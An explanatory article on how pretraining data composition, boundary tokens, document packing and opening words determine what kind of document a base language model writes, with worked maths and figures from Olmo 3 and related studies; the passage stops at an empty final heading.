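# How pretraining data composition shapes what a base language model writes

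## Base models, continuations and training mixtures

A base language model is a neural network trained only to continue text. Its developers train it on trillions of words of web pages, computer code, academic papers and other writing. The finished model continues whatever opening it receives, whether that is a recipe, a court judgment or half of a Python function. If it receives no opening, whether it writes a news story, a shopping page or something else depends largely on the mix of texts in its training data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, and further training turns them into assistants that respond to people.

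### Tokens and next-token prediction

Language models handle text as tokens, chunks of characters that are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of words. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The word "Tokenization" takes two tokens, while "is" with the space before it takes one. The number 127 is one token and 677 is two. These splits look arbitrary because they are based on frequency counts. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds a new token for that pair, and repeats. In a toy example, three rounds shorten "aaabdaaabac" from eleven tokens to five. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

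For any stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary: the chance that this token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a miniature vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares these numbers with the word that really follows in the training text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Over a passage of T predictions the training program averages these penalties:

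$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Training then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss L, and moves on to the next batch of text. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next token in the document is always the right answer.

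To generate text with a language model, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and repeats. During training the model always predicts from real text, but during generation it also predicts from its own earlier output, so the first few tokens strongly affect what follows. If they read like the start of a recipe, the most likely next tokens are ones that belong in a recipe.

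### The boundary token

Where the drawing starts and stops depends on how developers feed documents into training. Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, describes the standard procedure in its guide, *The Smol Training Playbook*. The model trains on sequences of a fixed length, say 4,000 tokens, but documents vary in length, and filling the gaps with blanks would waste computing time. So developers shuffle the documents, join them end to end with a special token after each one, and cut the stream into equal pieces. In the guide's example, one piece holds a granola bar recipe (400 tokens), a short Python function (300), an article on climate change (1,000) and the beginning of a longer Python file that continues in the next piece.

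The boundary token is a special token that marks the end of one document and the start of the next. It is defined outside the ordinary merging process. The model learns to predict it like any other token, so when the model samples it during writing, the document is over and the program can stop.

The boundary token also marks where a document starts. In a corpus of several billion documents, it comes just before the opening words of a new document several billion times. Because the order is random, the granola recipe gives no hint that a Python function comes next. The model can therefore learn only how documents in the corpus tend to begin, and how often they begin each way. If someone gives a base model the boundary token alone and starts sampling, the output is an unprompted continuation, a document written with no topic, task or opening words to work from.

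For *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) assembled data on 92 open base models and drew 5,000 to 10,000 such continuations per model without a prompt. They started each text from the model's beginning-of-sequence token, or from its end-of-sequence token if it had no separate beginning token. They used the texts as indirect evidence of what was in the training corpora, which few developers release in full.

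### One request, two kinds of model

For a base model, the request "List three causes of World War I." is the start of a document, and several kinds of document could start that way. An answer key would continue with the causes, and a worksheet with the second question. On a homework site, the next line might be the name of the student who posted the question.

The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) describes a test that gave this request to the base version of Ministral-3-8B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The output looked like part of a homework-help page, with a user name and ID number, a date in November 2013, a heading announcing one answer, and an invitation to add another. When prompts looked like quiz questions, the base model tended to write more quiz questions. The assistant version of the same model wrote responses laid out for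 a reader, with headings, bold type and numbered lists. The demonstration is good evidence that base models do this, but it is poor evidence of how often, because it used one fairly small model, three runs per prompt, and a setting that strongly favours the most likely tokens.

More questions are a reasonable continuation of a question because lists of questions are common in the training text, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out. To get answers instead, developers continue training the model on text that has a user marker before each question and a model marker before a good answer. With enough of this training, an answer becomes the most likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin call this stage instruction tuning, and it uses the same loss as pretraining. A second stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of responses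 that people have compared and trains the model towards the better one in each pair. Post-training covers everything done after pretraining to make a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

Base models differ widely in how often they answer a question rather than continue its text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition-style mathematics problems with no surrounding instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response attempted an answer or only continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models produced answers 100% of the time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate of the group, and the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. Putting the problem in a suitable template raised the rate for the DeepSeek models and Meta's Llama. The researchers attribute Qwen's rate to pretraining text that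 included questions joined directly to their answers. This is still a hypothesis, but a fairly plausible one, since Qwen's developers had reported using question-and-answer data from chat models to pretrain the mathematical versions.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a base model with about one billion parameters (adjustable weights) on grade-school arithmetic problems. Given only the question, the model wrote its longest responses, averaging 273 tokens, and just 17.4% of them had the expected answer format. The paper attributes this to the model continuing the question rather than to bad arithmetic. A prompt that described the desired answer tags raised that share to 62.6%, but only 0.08% of responses were correct. The model had taken the answer format from the prompt and filled it with pretraining text. Some of the correctly tagged responses repeated the question,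 and one contained scraps of what looked like web page code.

The word "base" on a released model means that post-training has not happened yet, but the model may already have been trained on instructions. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, are unusually frank about this. Their paper, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), documents a late stage of base-model training on 100 billion tokens. By its labels, well over half of that material is synthetic, meaning that another language model wrote or rewrote it. The material includes instructions with responses, exam-style questions and worked reasoning. The developers still call the result a base model, which is normal usage.

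### What goes into a training corpus

Most training text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes snapshots of billions of pages. Developers remove duplicates and boilerplate, then use classifiers, called quality filters, to decide which pages to keep. They add program code from GitHub, academic papers, encyclopedias and, in many corpora, books. *Dolma* (2024), the corpus for an earlier generation of Olmo models, includes public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. Developers may also add synthetic text, either as its own category or as rewritten versions of pages from the other categories.

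These categories, called sources, are coarse. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues used five (web, code, books, reference and academic), largely because papers about models seldom describe their data in more detail. The web source alone includes forum threads, product listings, recipes and local news. Olmo 3's developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, but not by format, so their published figures would not give the share of pages that were forum threads.

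The training mixture is the proportion of training data that comes from each source. Developers choose these proportions, which can differ greatly from those in the data they collected. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, of which 87% came from Common Crawl pages and about 1.5% was code. They trained many small models on different mixtures, used the results to estimate which proportions would do best on a set of tests, and chose a mixture with 76.1% web pages and 6.9% code. To reach that share of code, they had to use the code data roughly three times.

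The main pretraining mixture, of 5.93 trillion tokens, looked like this. The document shares and average lengths follow from the published counts by division.

| Source | Tokens | Token share | Documents | Document share | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 3.15 billion | 81.4% | 1,430 |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% | 83.8 million | 2.2% | 9,610 |
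| Code (GitHub) | 409 billion | 6.9% | 526 million | 13.6% | 780 |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% | 95.5 million | 2.5% | 1,590 |
| Papers from arXiv, in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 9.1 million | 0.2% | 5,580 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 4.2 million | 0.1% | 590 |

Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply about one token in 2,400. The table has no separate row for ordinary books, although they are a standard source in older corpora. It also has no row for synthetic text, because the developers held back question-and-answer pairs, chats and similar material for the later stages.

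### Token share and document share

The table gives two percentages for each source, and they can differ by a factor of six. Token share is the source's fraction of all training tokens, and document share is its fraction of all training documents. In a corpus of nine web pages with 1,000 tokens each and one paper with 9,000, the paper has a token share of 50% and a document share of 10%.

Average length accounts for the whole difference. If source *s* has token share $\tau_s$ and its documents average $\ell_s$ tokens, its document share is

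$$d_s = \frac{\tau_s/\ell_s}{\sum_j \tau_j/\ell_j}$$

The longer a source's documents are, the smaller its share of documents relative to its share of tokens. In Olmo 3's mixture, the academic PDFs have almost twice as many tokens as the code, yet there are more than six code files for every PDF. Developers nearly always publish token shares, since processing cost depends on tokens. But an unprompted continuation begins where a document begins, so document counts are a more natural basis for predicting what kind of text the model will start. Token shares alone would suggest that Olmo 3 starts an academic paper about twice as often as a code file, even though its mixture contains far more code files.

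The document counts are a little rough. A document counts in full even if training used only one of its tokens. Repeated copies also seem to count separately, because the mixture has 526 million code files and the pool it came from has only 167 million. Neither effect is big enough to explain a gap of this size.

Even a mixture as well documented as this one leaves three questions open. What determines the kind of document a base model writes when it is prompted with only a boundary token? How much do curated web pages and synthetic text change that result? How well does the mixture predict the finished model's loss, abilities and behaviour?

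## Why unprompted text follows the training mixture

A base model that starts from only a boundary token tends to write each kind of document about as often as that kind occurred in its training data. If 13.6% of the training documents were code files, as in Olmo 3's main mixture, roughly 13.6% of the unprompted continuations should be code. This follows from the loss function under assumptions that real training only partly meets.

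### The mixture and the loss

Treat the corpus as a probability distribution p over whole documents. Source *i* supplies a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the documents, and $p_i$ is the distribution of documents within that source. Then

$$p(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(x)$$

To draw a document from p, pick a source with probabilities $\alpha_i$ and then pick a document from it.

The model also defines a distribution q over whole documents, where q(x) is the product of the model's next-token probabilities from the first token after one boundary token up to the next boundary token. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that without the opening boundary token, the model would have to predict a document's first token from an empty sequence, so in practice it would get no training on first tokens. Adding the token gives the loss a term for how documents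 begin.

The loss on one document is −ln q(x). Its average over documents drawn from p has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\ln q(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\ln p(x)]}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

H(p) is the entropy of the corpus, which measures how unpredictable its documents are and does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The best possible model therefore gives every document its probability in the corpus. Sampling from this model is the same as sampling from p, so a sampled document comes from source *i* with probability $\alpha_i$. Training programs average the loss over tokens instead of documents, which divides the loss by the average document length and does not change which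 model is best.

In the ideal model, the source emerges over the first few tokens, without a separate step to pick it. If the first token is "import", for example, most of the remaining probability is on code. The result also requires sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Why a model keeps its rare sources

Real models never reach q = p, so it matters what kinds of error are expensive. Suppose that every document belongs to exactly one source, that the model writes documents from source *i* with probability $\beta_i$, and that $q_i$ is its distribution within that source. Then

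$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i} + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

The $\beta_i$ terms penalize the model for writing text like each source's too often or too rarely, and the $q_i$ terms penalize it for writing that text badly.

If a model gave no probability to a source that supplies 1% of documents, its loss would be infinite, because training would eventually reach a document with zero probability under the model. This follows from the order of p and q, since KL(p‖q) averages over the training data. KL(q‖p) averages over the model's own samples, so a model could drop the source and spread its 1% over the others, and KL(q‖p) would be only 0.01. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes log loss as a coverage metric because a model can get a low loss only by covering as much of the reference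 text as possible.

The penalty is small, though, unless the model omits a source completely. A model that wrote the 1% source only 0.1% of the time would have a loss about 0.014 higher per document, or 0.000014 per token if documents average 1,000 tokens. That difference is too small to see on a loss curve, which raises the question of why training would correct it.

An argument from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, helps here. Take any set S of documents, multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor s, and rescale so that everything still sums to one. The expected loss becomes

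$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(S)\ln s + \ln\big(1 - q(S) + s\,q(S)\big)$$

and its slope at s = 1 is q(S) − p(S). If the model writes documents from S too rarely, the slope is negative, and raising s a little lowers the loss. At a minimum the two totals have to agree. Kalai and colleagues applied this to the set of strings whose probability exceeds a threshold, but the algebra works for any set, including all the documents from one source. It does require a model flexible enough to make the adjustment, and an optimiser that gets close to the minimum.

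A language model can make such an adjustment only through its next-token probabilities. To write books more often, it has to raise the probability of typical book openings, even though many books and web pages start with the same word. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied when a model can do this. They sorted a model's possible outputs into classes and proved that the class probabilities are calibrated exactly when no reweighting of a certain simple kind would lower the loss. They conjectured that a base model learns these reweightings if it can easily predict, before writing anything, how likely its output is to fall in each class.

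Tests of this conjecture on question answering used four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tests sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. When 70% of the samples gave the same answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Calibration broke down when the models reasoned step by step before answering, as the conjecture predicts, because the answer is then hard to predict at the start. It also broke down after post-training.

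These experiments did not involve sources, but unprompted continuation looks like an easy case for the theory because the prompt is always the same and the class probabilities are a short, fixed list. A model needs only four numbers to get the shares of five sources right, since they sum to one, but it needs far more to write a convincing book. As capacity shrinks, the quality of the books should therefore fall well before their share becomes wrong, although very poor books may no longer be recognisable as books.

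### Which share counts

In these equations $\alpha_i$ is a share of documents. A 100,000-token book gives the model 100,000 predictions to learn from, but only one of them is for the token right after a boundary token. A short web page also supplies one.

Suppose web pages make up 80% of the training tokens and average 1,000 tokens each, and books make up the other 20% and average 100,000. A million tokens then contain 800 web pages and 2 books, so books are about 0.25% of the documents. A model that matched its corpus perfectly would start a book in about 1 of every 400 unprompted samples.

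If the model could write every document to its end, books would still make up 20% of the tokens it produced, because each book would be so long. In practice, researchers stop each sample after a fixed number of tokens and count samples, so the proportion of book samples follows books' share of documents rather than tokens.

Splitting documents changes the share of books. Books are longer than the sequences most models train on, so developers have to divide them. If they cut the 2 books into pieces of 4,000 tokens and put a boundary token before each piece, the books become 50 pieces and their share rises to 50 out of 850, about 5.9%. Only one piece in 25 starts at the beginning of a book, so most of the book text the model writes would start in the middle of a chapter.

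A third arrangement is possible when a model has separate beginning and end tokens. Developers may pack several web pages into one 4,000-token sequence and put the beginning token only at the front. A million tokens make 250 sequences, about 50 of which start inside a book.

| Where the starting token appears | Starts in web text | Starts in books | Book share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each whole document | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |
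| Before each document or 4,000-token piece | 800 | 50 | 5.9% |
| Only before each packed 4,000-token sequence | 200 | 50 | 20% |

The same corpus can give book shares that differ by a factor of 80, depending on a formatting decision that developers often leave out of their papers. In the packed arrangement, the two special tokens give different results. Samples that start from the beginning token follow the 20% book share, while samples that start from the end token, which comes after every complete document, follow the 0.25% share.

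The standard procedure joins documents and cuts the stream into equal pieces, which is closest to the table's top row. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026), for example, uses windows of 1,024 tokens. A window that starts in the middle of a book has no boundary token before it, so the model still learns that boundary tokens precede the actual starts of documents.

With this recipe, nearly every boundary token in training follows the end of an unrelated document. If documents average 1,500 tokens, roughly as in Olmo 3's mixture, only about one window in 1,500 starts with a boundary token. An unprompted continuation always starts that way, so the model has to carry over what it learned from boundary tokens in mid-window. This is an assumption, but probably a safe one, since documents are in random order and the preceding text doesn't help predict the next one.

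Some evidence suggests that the first few positions in a sequence need special handling. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), small transformers learned artificial random processes for which the best achievable loss was known. In a coin-flip experiment, the match to the theoretical curve depended critically on a beginning-of-sequence token. The researchers think the token lets the network treat the start of a sequence differently from the rest.

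Other developers avoid arbitrary cuts. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and sequences of 8 tokens. The usual method, which joins the documents and cuts the result every 8 tokens, breaks three of them. Their method, best-fit packing, breaks only the 14-token document, which is too long for one sequence, and then combines the pieces to waste little space. On a corpus of about a billion web pages, it needed only 0.0024% more sequences than the usual method. Long documents still end up in pieces, and the last piece of a book can share a sequence with several short pages.

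*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes splitting long documents between sentences, paragraphs or sections before packing them. The training software would otherwise have produced examples with no beginning-of-sequence token, and omitting that token substantially worsens the results of Google's Gemma models. An example that starts at a section heading has a better opening than one that starts mid-sentence, but it still starts partway through the original document.

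### Repeating a source

Developers often use a small, valuable source several times. If they go through source *i* $r_i$ times, its share becomes

$$\alpha_i' = \frac{r_i\,\alpha_i}{\sum_j r_j\,\alpha_j}$$

If the model trains on the books in the example four times and the web pages once, books rise from 20% to 50% of the tokens and take half of the computation. But only 8 of the 808 openings in training would come from books, so the model would still begin a book in only about one in a hundred samples.

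Olmo 3's developers raised the share of mathematical web pages in the training mixture by repeating them and by leaving out other documents. Ettinger and colleagues collected 21.4 million of these pages, about 0.2% of the documents in their pool. The final mixture has 95.5 million, counting repeats, or 2.5% of its documents. Repetition accounts for a factor of about 4.5, and the rest of the increase comes from cutting the total number of documents by more than half, mostly by leaving out ordinary web pages. The developers kept repetition of any one category below roughly four to seven passes.

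Removing duplicates, by contrast, greatly reduced the share of any type of page that websites copy heavily. In the same project, exact copies made up 67% of the web documents that had passed the first filters, and deleting them reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. The p in the equations therefore describes the corpus as the training program read it, after all the deletions and repeats, which can differ greatly from the web.

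When a passage is repeated in the training data, its frequency in the output rises much faster than the number of repetitions. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of unprompted text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for passages copied from the training data. A passage that occurred 10 times in training appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The models hardly ever reproduced passages that occurred only once. Doubling the number of passes through the whole corpus roughly tripled the copying.

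A model that fit its finite corpus perfectly would only reproduce documents from it, each at its exact frequency. The models in this study were far from that, since only about one in 1,000 of the 100-character stretches they generated was a copy. They gave most of the probability to new documents that resemble the ones in the corpus. The total probability for a source, counting these new documents, can still match its share of the corpus even though the probabilities of its individual documents change. The mixture argument depends only on that total.

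### How closely trained models match a known distribution

Nobody knows the true p for ordinary text, so researchers have built artificial languages for which p is known. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues used the numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. They defined various probability distributions over the numbers, drew a training set equal in size to 10% of the language, and trained a small GPT-2-style model with 6.3 million parameters from scratch. Then they compared the model's probabilities with the true ones.

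| True distribution | KL before training | KL after training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all numbers equally likely) | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Linear (larger numbers more likely) | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Binomial (nearly everything close to one million) | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The model fit the uniform, linear and 10-number cases very well. Its KL for the binomial case is very high, but KL is extremely sensitive to errors where the true probability is almost zero, and the model's curve followed the peak well. The model did fail on the 3-number wave. To predict it, the model would need to compute remainders after division by 3, which aren't visible in words like "twenty seven". It learned to treat all numbers alike instead.

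A model should be able to match the shares of different sources fairly easily, because sources differ in their surface text. Code files open with import lines or licence notices, and academic papers open with a title and an abstract. Proportions that don't show in the wording, such as the share of web pages whose claims are true, should be harder to match.

When the researchers joined several numbers into passages, the distribution of first numbers stayed close to the original. This is the closest these experiments come to testing document openings. The model consistently gave too much probability to short numbers such as "one", which occur very often inside longer numbers, as if it only partly distinguished complete texts from fragments. If large models do the same, phrases that are common in the middle of documents will open unprompted text slightly too often. This is only a hint, because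 the experiments used a 37-word vocabulary, which is far simpler than English.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used text closer to real language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the target language, so that they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million samples of this output. These models underestimated the probability of fresh samples, most of all for rare sentences. Training on 30 million samples reduced the error, but the error levelled off well above zero.

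The models had assigned the missing probability to nonsense. When the researchers damaged sentences by swapping, deleting or inserting tokens, the models overestimated the probability of the damaged versions. This is expected from a loss that heavily penalizes omissions, because a model trained to cover everything in the data also gives some probability to text that isn't there. The study scored individual sentences and did not add up totals for categories of text, so the effect on each source's share is unknown. If every source lost the same fraction to nonsense, the proportions among the readable samples would not change.

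Errors also build up as a text gets longer. If q equalled p, the entropy of the model's own writing would equal its loss on human writing. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that the entropy of GPT-2's text instead rises as the text goes on. Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on base models of up to 72 billion parameters, giving each one 128 tokens of real text and letting it continue for up to 1,024. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of the text, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. They attribute this to the model occasionally sampling a rare token. Because its training data contains few examples of what follows such a token, the text it generates next moves further from human writing.

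Larger models were hardly better at this for encyclopedia passages and stories, though they improved on code. At the rate the researchers estimated for prose, reducing the error tenfold would take around ten billion times as much data. These errors are less of a problem for the mixture argument because the kind of document is usually clear within a sample's first few dozen tokens, before much drift has built up. The opening is therefore better evidence of the source than the thousandth token.

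*Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes a proof that one model trained on several sources can have a tighter error bound than separate models trained on each. The proof requires sources that are similar enough to share parameters, and a model with adequate capacity. It concerns how well the model writes within a source, given the source's label, so it supports the $q_i$ half of the equation but does not address the shares.

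Tests on real corpora, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, broadly agree with the prediction for web text. They are harder to interpret than tests on artificial languages, because many models were never trained on a single mixture. The derivation assumes that p stays fixed throughout training. When developers change the proportions near the end, the finished model's output is skewed towards the most recent training data.

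## How the opening words and sampling settings redirect a continuation

A base model's output matches the proportions of its training mixture only when it starts from the boundary token alone. A prompt of two or three words can override them, because some kinds of document begin with those words far more often than other kinds do. Sampling settings can also shift the proportions, even without a prompt.

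### The opening as evidence

As before, source *i* supplies a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the training documents. Let $p_i(\text{opening})$ be the probability that a document from that source begins with a given opening. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a document with this opening comes from source *i*:

$$P(i \mid \text{opening}) = \frac{\alpha_i\, p_i(\text{opening})}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, p_j(\text{opening})}$$

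This is the posterior probability of the source, and $\alpha_i$ is its prior probability. An ideal model's next-token probabilities are an average over the sources, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$p(w \mid \text{opening}) = \sum_i P(i \mid \text{opening})\; p_i(w \mid \text{opening})$$

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes next-token prediction as inferring a hidden property of a text from the words so far, then predicting the next word given that property. The description has the same form for any hidden property.

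Suppose that 80% of the training documents are web pages, 15% are code files and 5% are textbook sections, and that a textbook section is 1,000 times as likely as a web page or code file to open with "Exercise 1."

| Source | Share of documents | Relative likelihood of "Exercise 1." | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 1.6% |
| Code | 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3% |
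| Textbooks | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 98.1% |

Two opening words have raised the probability of a textbook continuation from 5% to 98%. The training mixture still matters, because it determines how much evidence the opening must provide to make a given source likely. If textbooks made up only 0.05% of the documents, the same two words would raise the probability to about 33%, and most continuations would be something else, such as a web page with a workout plan.

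Even an opening that names no topic gives evidence about the kind of document it begins. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 neutral prompts, including "Actually," and "This article presents,". The first could open a forum comment and the second an abstract, but neither is likely to open a code file. Continuations of neutral prompts therefore reflect a reweighted version of the training mixture, and Kwon and Zou found that topics varied somewhat between prompt styles.

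### Why the first sentence holds the rest in place

Without a prompt, the model samples its own opening tokens. If they are "Exercise 1.", the text is 98% likely to continue as a textbook, just as it would be if a person had typed them.

The probabilities then tend to stay put. Let x be the text so far. Averaged over the next token that the model might draw, the posterior does not change:

$$\sum_w p(w \mid x)\, P(i \mid x, w) = \sum_w P(i \mid x)\, p_i(w \mid x) = P(i \mid x)$$

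A sample whose textbook probability has reached 98% can still move away from textbooks, but it rarely does. By a standard inequality for processes with this averaging property, the chance that the other sources' combined probability ever climbs from 1.9% to 50% is at most 1.9/50, or about 4%. The same equation explains why textbooks keep their 5% share across many unprompted samples, even though the opening words of each sample move its textbook probability towards zero or one.

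The odds between two sources shift faster when the sources differ more. Each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two sources give it. If the logarithm of that ratio averages 0.5 per token in favour of textbooks, twenty tokens multiply the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That raises the probability that the text comes from a textbook from 5% to 99.9%, even if no single word is as strong a clue as "Exercise".

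In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) developed a general theory of this narrowing. They imagine a model that writes stories about cats or dogs. They delete the last few tokens of a finished cat story and let the model write a new ending. The new version will probably still be about a cat if the first mention of the cat remains, but it may be about a dog if that mention was deleted. The steps between these two outcomes form a critical window, in which the sample narrows to one part of the model's distribution. They proved bounds on where such windows fall for any mixture, without assuming a particular form for the text.

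One of their lemmas is easy to apply to sources. Take two equally common sources, and let D be the total variation distance between their openings, which is 0 if the openings have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. When the text comes from one source, the average posterior probability of the other, given the opening, is at most ½√(1 − D²), or about 7% when D = 0.99.

A single token can sometimes redirect a continuation. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Billy woke up in a", which leads to very different stories if the next word is "hotel" or "spaceship". To look for these "forking tokens", they took one response from GPT-3.5, swapped in other likely tokens at each position, and generated many new endings from each. On one trivia question, the most probable final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney,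 until the 34th token. After that, nearly all the endings gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of the forking tokens were spaces or punctuation marks.

A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), sampled hundreds of new endings from each position in a text and found that the outcomes change smoothly from one position to the next, except for sharp jumps at a few tokens. Both studies tracked answers to questions in post-trained models. They show that an outcome can become fixed abruptly, but they didn't measure how soon a base model's continuations settle into one kind of document.

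### Evidence that models infer hidden topics

The formulas describe an ideal model, but a trained model might instead rely on the last few words and never form a representation of the whole document.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the posterior to explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". In the paper's theory, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of an encyclopedia biography, and the model has to infer it to predict later sentences well. Each new example in the prompt reduces the probability of every wrong concept relative to the right one by some factor on average, so with enough examples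 nearly all the probability is on the right concept.

Prompts like this one are unusual documents, because a real biography goes on from nationality to occupation instead of jumping to another person. The proof holds despite this mismatch only if each example gives more evidence about the concept than the odd format takes away. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text with hidden concepts. These models learned from examples in the prompt, and learned better with more and longer examples. When the researchers removed the concept structure from the training data, the models no longer learned from the prompt. Larger models learned better from the prompt even when their pretraining loss was the same, a result the theory does not cover.

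Language models' internal activations provide more direct evidence. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) used a topic model, a statistical method that describes each document as a blend of topics such as war, weather or sport. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict that blend from a language model's activations. On newsgroup posts with 20 topics, the probe's main topic matched the topic model's 61.4% of the time for GPT-2 and 62.6% for Llama 2, compared with 27.3% for an untrained GPT-2 with random weights.

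On Wikipedia articles, probes identified the topic with 86.7% accuracy from the trained GPT-2 and 58.1% from the untrained one. Individual words reveal much of a document's topic, and a probe can detect this even in an untrained network, so the meaningful figure is the gap between the two scores. The probes were also more accurate at positions where the language model predicted the next token better, as expected if knowing the topic helps prediction. The theorem behind the study assumes that word order doesn't matter, which is a tolerable simplification for topics even though it is false for sentences.

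In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on sequences that were unlikely to be in their training data. The sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move randomly among a few hidden states and emit a letter at each move. The prompts were up to 20,000 letters long and contained only F, Q and V. To predict the next letter as well as possible, a model has to track the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced this part of the activations with an unrelated set of probabilities, the models' predictions became much worse, so the models were using the information.

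These results call for caution because the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, and the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions stopped improving. The main model they studied, Qwen3.5-9B, also typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses the last four or so letters, even though its activations contained more information than that. An opening sentence is much shorter, but it is in a language the model has already learned, from sources it has seen millions of times.

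*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents the main challenge to the Bayesian account. Suppose a prompt lists 50 flips of a biased coin and the model generates more. The generated flips carry no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's estimate of the bias should stay the same when averaged over many continuations. When Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models generated 25 more flips, most stayed within the range expected of a true Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4 did not. With 100 more flips, violations were common. In a similar test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly broke the rule.

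Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which seems right for exact inference. But inferring a document's source requires much less precision than estimating a coin's bias, and the models did best on short continuations, where a sample settles on its source. Their failures on longer continuations suggest that a sample may drift from its original kind of document more often than the 4% bound allows.

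Another objection is that "inferring a concept" could mean predicting as if one knew a rule or being able to state it, and these are apparently different skills. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models 100 or 200 labelled examples that fitted exactly one rule. The models often labelled new cases correctly but could not state the rule, and tended to include irrelevant conditions. A base model likewise doesn't need to be able to name the source it is imitating.

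### Source labels in front of documents

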